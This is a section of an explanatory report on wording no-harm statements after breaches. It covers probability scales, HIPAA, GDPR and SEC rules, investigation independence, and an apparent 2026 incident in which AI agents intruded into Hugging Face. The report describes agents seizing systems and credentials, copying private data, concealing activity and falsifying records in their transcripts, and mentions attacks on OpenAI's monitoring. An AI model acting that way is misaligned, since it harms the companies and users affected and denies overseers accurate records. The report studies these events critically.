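Intelligence analysts attach agreed probability ranges to common words. In the US standard, Intelligence Community Directive 203, "likely" means 55–80%, "very likely" 80–95% and "almost certain" 95–99%. Analysts also rate their confidence as high, moderate or low, depending on the quality of their sources. They keep likelihood and confidence in separate sentences so that readers don't mix them up.

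Many forensic scientists grade the strength of the evidence instead. A 2015 guideline from the European Network of Forensic Science Institutes assigns verbal labels to ranges of the likelihood ratio. A ratio of 2–10 is "weak support", 10–100 is "moderate support" and 1,000–10,000 is "strong support".

The two scales can describe the same empty search in very different terms. Suppose that intruders leave something behind in 30% of similar cases:

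| Chance that the search finds what is there | Likelihood ratio for "nothing left" | Forensic scale | Chance that nothing is left | Intelligence scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 1 | No support | 70% | Likely |
| 80% | 5 | Weak support | 92% | Very likely |
| 95% | 20 | Moderate support | 98% | Almost certain |

In the first row, even before anyone had looked, the company could truthfully say that the intruder "likely" left nothing. A company that uses a probability word should therefore state its starting assumption and how much the search added.

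The forensic scale avoids that problem but creates another. In experiments that Kristy Martire and colleagues published in 2013, people who were told that evidence weakly supported a claim sometimes became less inclined to believe it. A customer might take "weak support for the conclusion that nothing remains" as a warning. Most investigations cannot claim "strong support", which would require a search that misses no more than one trace in 1,000.

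Neither scale gives a separate grade for evidence that the intruder could have altered. In 2002, Eoghan Casey proposed a scale for digital evidence that accounts for tampering. It runs from C0, where the evidence contradicts known facts, to C6, where it is beyond question. Evidence from a single source without protection against tampering is C2. Evidence from several independent unprotected sources that agree is C4, and C5 requires protected independent sources.

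On its own, the agents' message board in the July case would rate C2 on Casey's scale, because the agents had administrator rights on the server that held it. Where the transcripts confirm a message, the finding could rise to C4. The scale wouldn't help with an attack that left no record on the board or in the transcripts, so a company still has to describe its coverage separately.

In the earlier example of a company with 100 servers, investigators had account lists from 80. If they could recognise every unauthorised account on those servers, the company could write: "It is very likely that the intruder left no extra administrator account, assuming that intruders create one in 30% of similar cases. Our confidence is moderate, because we had no account lists for 20 of our 100 servers." A reader who thinks 30% is too low can adjust the conclusion.

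### How the law treats doubt

US health privacy law puts the burden on the organisation that held the data. Under the breach rule in HIPAA, the main federal law on patient records, unauthorised access to unencrypted records counts as a breach unless the organisation demonstrates a low probability that someone compromised them. It has to consider at least four factors:

- how sensitive the information is and how easily someone could identify the patients
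- who received or used it
- whether that person actually acquired or viewed it
- how far the organisation has reduced the risk.

The rule doesn't give a percentage for "low". If the 50,000 documents in the earlier example of missing read logs were a clinic's patient records, "we found no evidence that anyone viewed them" would be weak evidence on the third factor. Without other evidence, the clinic would normally have to notify every affected patient within 60 days of discovering the breach.

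A number in an early legal notice may be only a placeholder. Change Healthcare, which processes medical claims, reported in July 2024 that a ransomware attack had affected 500 people. It later estimated that the attack had affected about 193 million.

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company has to notify the data protection authority within 72 hours of becoming aware of a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people's rights at risk. It can report in stages if it doesn't have all the facts by then. It also has to tell the people affected if the risk to them is likely to be high. The GDPR covers destruction, loss and alteration of personal data as well as disclosure, so a company can't avoid reporting merely by showing that no data left its systems.

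In November 2025 the European Commission proposed requiring companies to notify the authority only when a high risk is likely, and giving them 96 hours to do so. The European Parliament and the member states would have to adopt these changes before they took effect. The extra day would help investigators a little. The higher threshold would matter more in doubtful cases, because a company with inconclusive logs could more often decide that it didn't have to report, and the authority would then have no notice to question.

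Under US securities rules from 2023, a listed company has to disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor. The company can't delay that decision unreasonably. If it doesn't yet know a required fact, it has to say so in the filing, whereas it could leave this out of a press statement. It then has to amend the filing within four business days of learning the fact.

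A partial truth can also break securities law. In 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission charged the communications company Avaya over a filing in which it reported that an intruder had accessed a "limited number" of email messages. The commission said Avaya knew the intruder had also accessed at least 145 files in its cloud storage. Avaya paid $1 million to settle without admitting or denying the findings. Hugging Face's first disclosure likewise referred to "a limited set of internal datasets" without giving a number. That was reasonable three days after the agents lost access, but readers could not judge what "limited" meant.

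Reporting duties under AI incident laws mostly depend on whether a particular kind of harm has happened. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, gives developers of the most advanced models 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. Three of the four categories of incident require actual harm, such as death or injury. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. Nobody has reported injuries from the July intrusion, so it would fall under the fourth category or none. A developer that never looked for injuries could conclude that it had nothing to report under the other three.

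The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is closer to what investigators need. Signatories that develop the most advanced models agree to send an initial report within five days of learning that their model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, followed by regular updates and a final report. But neither California's law nor the EU code requires a measure of how thoroughly the developer searched.

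### Who controls the investigation

A company that reports harm may face lawsuits, fines and lost customers, so it has reason to choose the mildest wording its evidence allows. In the United States, outside lawyers often hire the forensic investigators, partly to make the findings harder for opponents to obtain in court. Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed people across the industry for a 2023 study of this practice and found that lawyers often told investigators not to write a full report, or to leave out recommendations.

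Courts don't always accept the arrangement. In 2020 a federal court ordered Capital One to give its investigators' report to customers who were suing the bank, because the bank would have commissioned much the same report without a lawsuit. Rulings like this can give lawyers another reason to keep findings off paper. A company may then publish "no evidence of theft" even though no document lists what its investigators examined. US privilege protects communications with lawyers, not the underlying facts, so a company can still publish a list of the systems, dates and records it checked.

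Outside investigators can independently confirm only what they are allowed to examine. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions about matters such as the agents' reasoning, collaboration and attempts at concealment. The extent of the security compromise was out of scope, so OpenAI can't cite METR's report as independent confirmation that the agents did no lasting damage. METR had also proposed studying whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern and how training had produced it, but the agreement left both out.

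OpenAI chose the dates and could redact any non-public information beyond the general terms of the work. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. OpenAI limited the public version to 30, so METR paraphrased some of the others. METR states at the start of the report that, except where noted, OpenAI made no other redactions important to its conclusions. Readers got more information under these terms than they would have if OpenAI had only had a right to approve the report. When METR (2025) reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for an earlier model, a nondisclosure agreement required OpenAI's approval before publication.

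Critics thought the 2026 terms were still too narrow. The Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) released a 9 September letter to OpenAI that cites a *New York Times* report. According to that report, the company dictated the terms and provided data from only one week. METR's account is largely consistent with the report. The official period ran from 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts METR reviewed came from 7 July or later.

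In Tech Policy Press' *The OpenAI Hugging Face Incident Demands Urgent Congressional Oversight*, the advocacy group Public Citizen asks what happened after Hugging Face contained the agents and before OpenAI discovered the activity. OpenAI has described how agents took over more of its systems in those six days, but METR's investigation stopped on 13 July. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of the period when agents had the most access to OpenAI.

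Two experts quoted by Common Dreams object that, as far as they know, everyone who examined the incident did so "at OpenAI’s discretion and with its consent". They are right about OpenAI's transcripts and internal systems, which no outsider could examine without an invitation, but they overlook Hugging Face's own investigation and the researchers who worked from public traces. The experts want a federal body with the power to compel documents and testimony.

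METR knew that a harsh report might discourage AI companies from inviting outsiders in future, and it acknowledges in the report that this affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction. It stands by its substantive claims. It also notes that it took no payment apart from computing credits for the analysis, and that OpenAI answered its questions and twice invited it back to work with more data.

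The additional data is the strongest part of this defence, because it showed that agents had falsified records in their transcripts, a finding that didn't make OpenAI look better. But readers can't tell which sentences were affected by METR's concern about future access.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes METR's proposal that companies log such incidents systematically and that independent researchers ideally investigate the most serious ones. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had since spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal monitoring system and had found several new weaknesses.

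The accounts from the victim and the operator aren't fully independent of each other. OpenAI writes that it contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. It also gave Hugging Face access to a restricted programme for security work, and its 21 July statement includes a friendly quotation from Hugging Face's chief executive. Agreement between the two companies is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between investigators who had no contact, though none of this shows that Hugging Face softened its findings.

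A company can make up for its report's lack of independence by publishing evidence that readers can check. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that Hugging Face's report includes code and evidence from its own systems, while OpenAI's is almost entirely text, with a table of events at the end.

Auditors could also check a company before an incident. The Office of Representative Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident* describes a bill from six members of the US House that would require developers of the most powerful models to undergo independent security audits by auditors accredited by the Commerce Department. Such an audit could test whether the company's logs would be complete enough to support a no-harm statement later.

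### Hugging Face's statement, rewritten

In its 16 July disclosure, Hugging Face was open about not having finished its review of customer data, but it put several assurances of different strength into one paragraph. The table lists them separately, along with what the companies and outside investigators have published since. The last column gives the date of the newest evidence for each claim.

| Claim | Scope and period | Evidence | Gaps | Date |
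|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agents copied private files and four code repositories, and accessed five customer datasets | Hugging Face's platform and internal systems, 10–13 July | Server logs, the agents' own logs, OpenAI's investigation | Some encrypted payloads remain unread; the finding of no bulk database copy covers only the machines examined | 26 August |
| Published packages and container images matched their expected hashes | Packages and images on release, checked after the intrusion | Comparison of hashes | The result depends on where the company kept the reference hashes; images built on 11–13 July need a separate check | 27 July |
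| A review found no tampering with other public models, datasets or Spaces | Users' public content, 10–13 July | Hugging Face's review of its platform | Agents held 14 users' credentials, so a change by an agent could look like the owner's | 27 July |
| No unauthorised code change reached a release | Private repositories that agents could write to, 11–13 July | Review of code changes and automated jobs | One proposed change ran a build job, and someone later deleted its branch | 26 August |
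| Hugging Face rebuilt the machines it knew to be compromised | Affected clusters, by 16 July | The company's own account | A compromised machine that nobody identified could have stayed in use | 16 July |
| Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew to be affected | Keys and tokens exposed by 13 July | The company's account; failed sign-ins in the agents' transcripts | The transcripts show only some credentials failing; the wider replacement had just begun on 16 July | 26 August |

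Only Hugging Face can supply some of the numbers, such as how many public repositories it reviewed and how many machines it checked for database copying. On 16 July, the first row would have needed the words "assessment unfinished" and a date for the next update.

Users can also act on the third row. In its disclosure, Hugging Face advised them to replace their access tokens and review recent activity on their accounts, but it didn't explain that an owner might be the only person who could recognise a false change. A short version for customers could read: "Intruders took data, including some private customer files. Our published software matches its reference hashes. We found no changes to other public models or datasets, but an intruder using your credentials would look like you, so please check every change to your repositories since 10 July."
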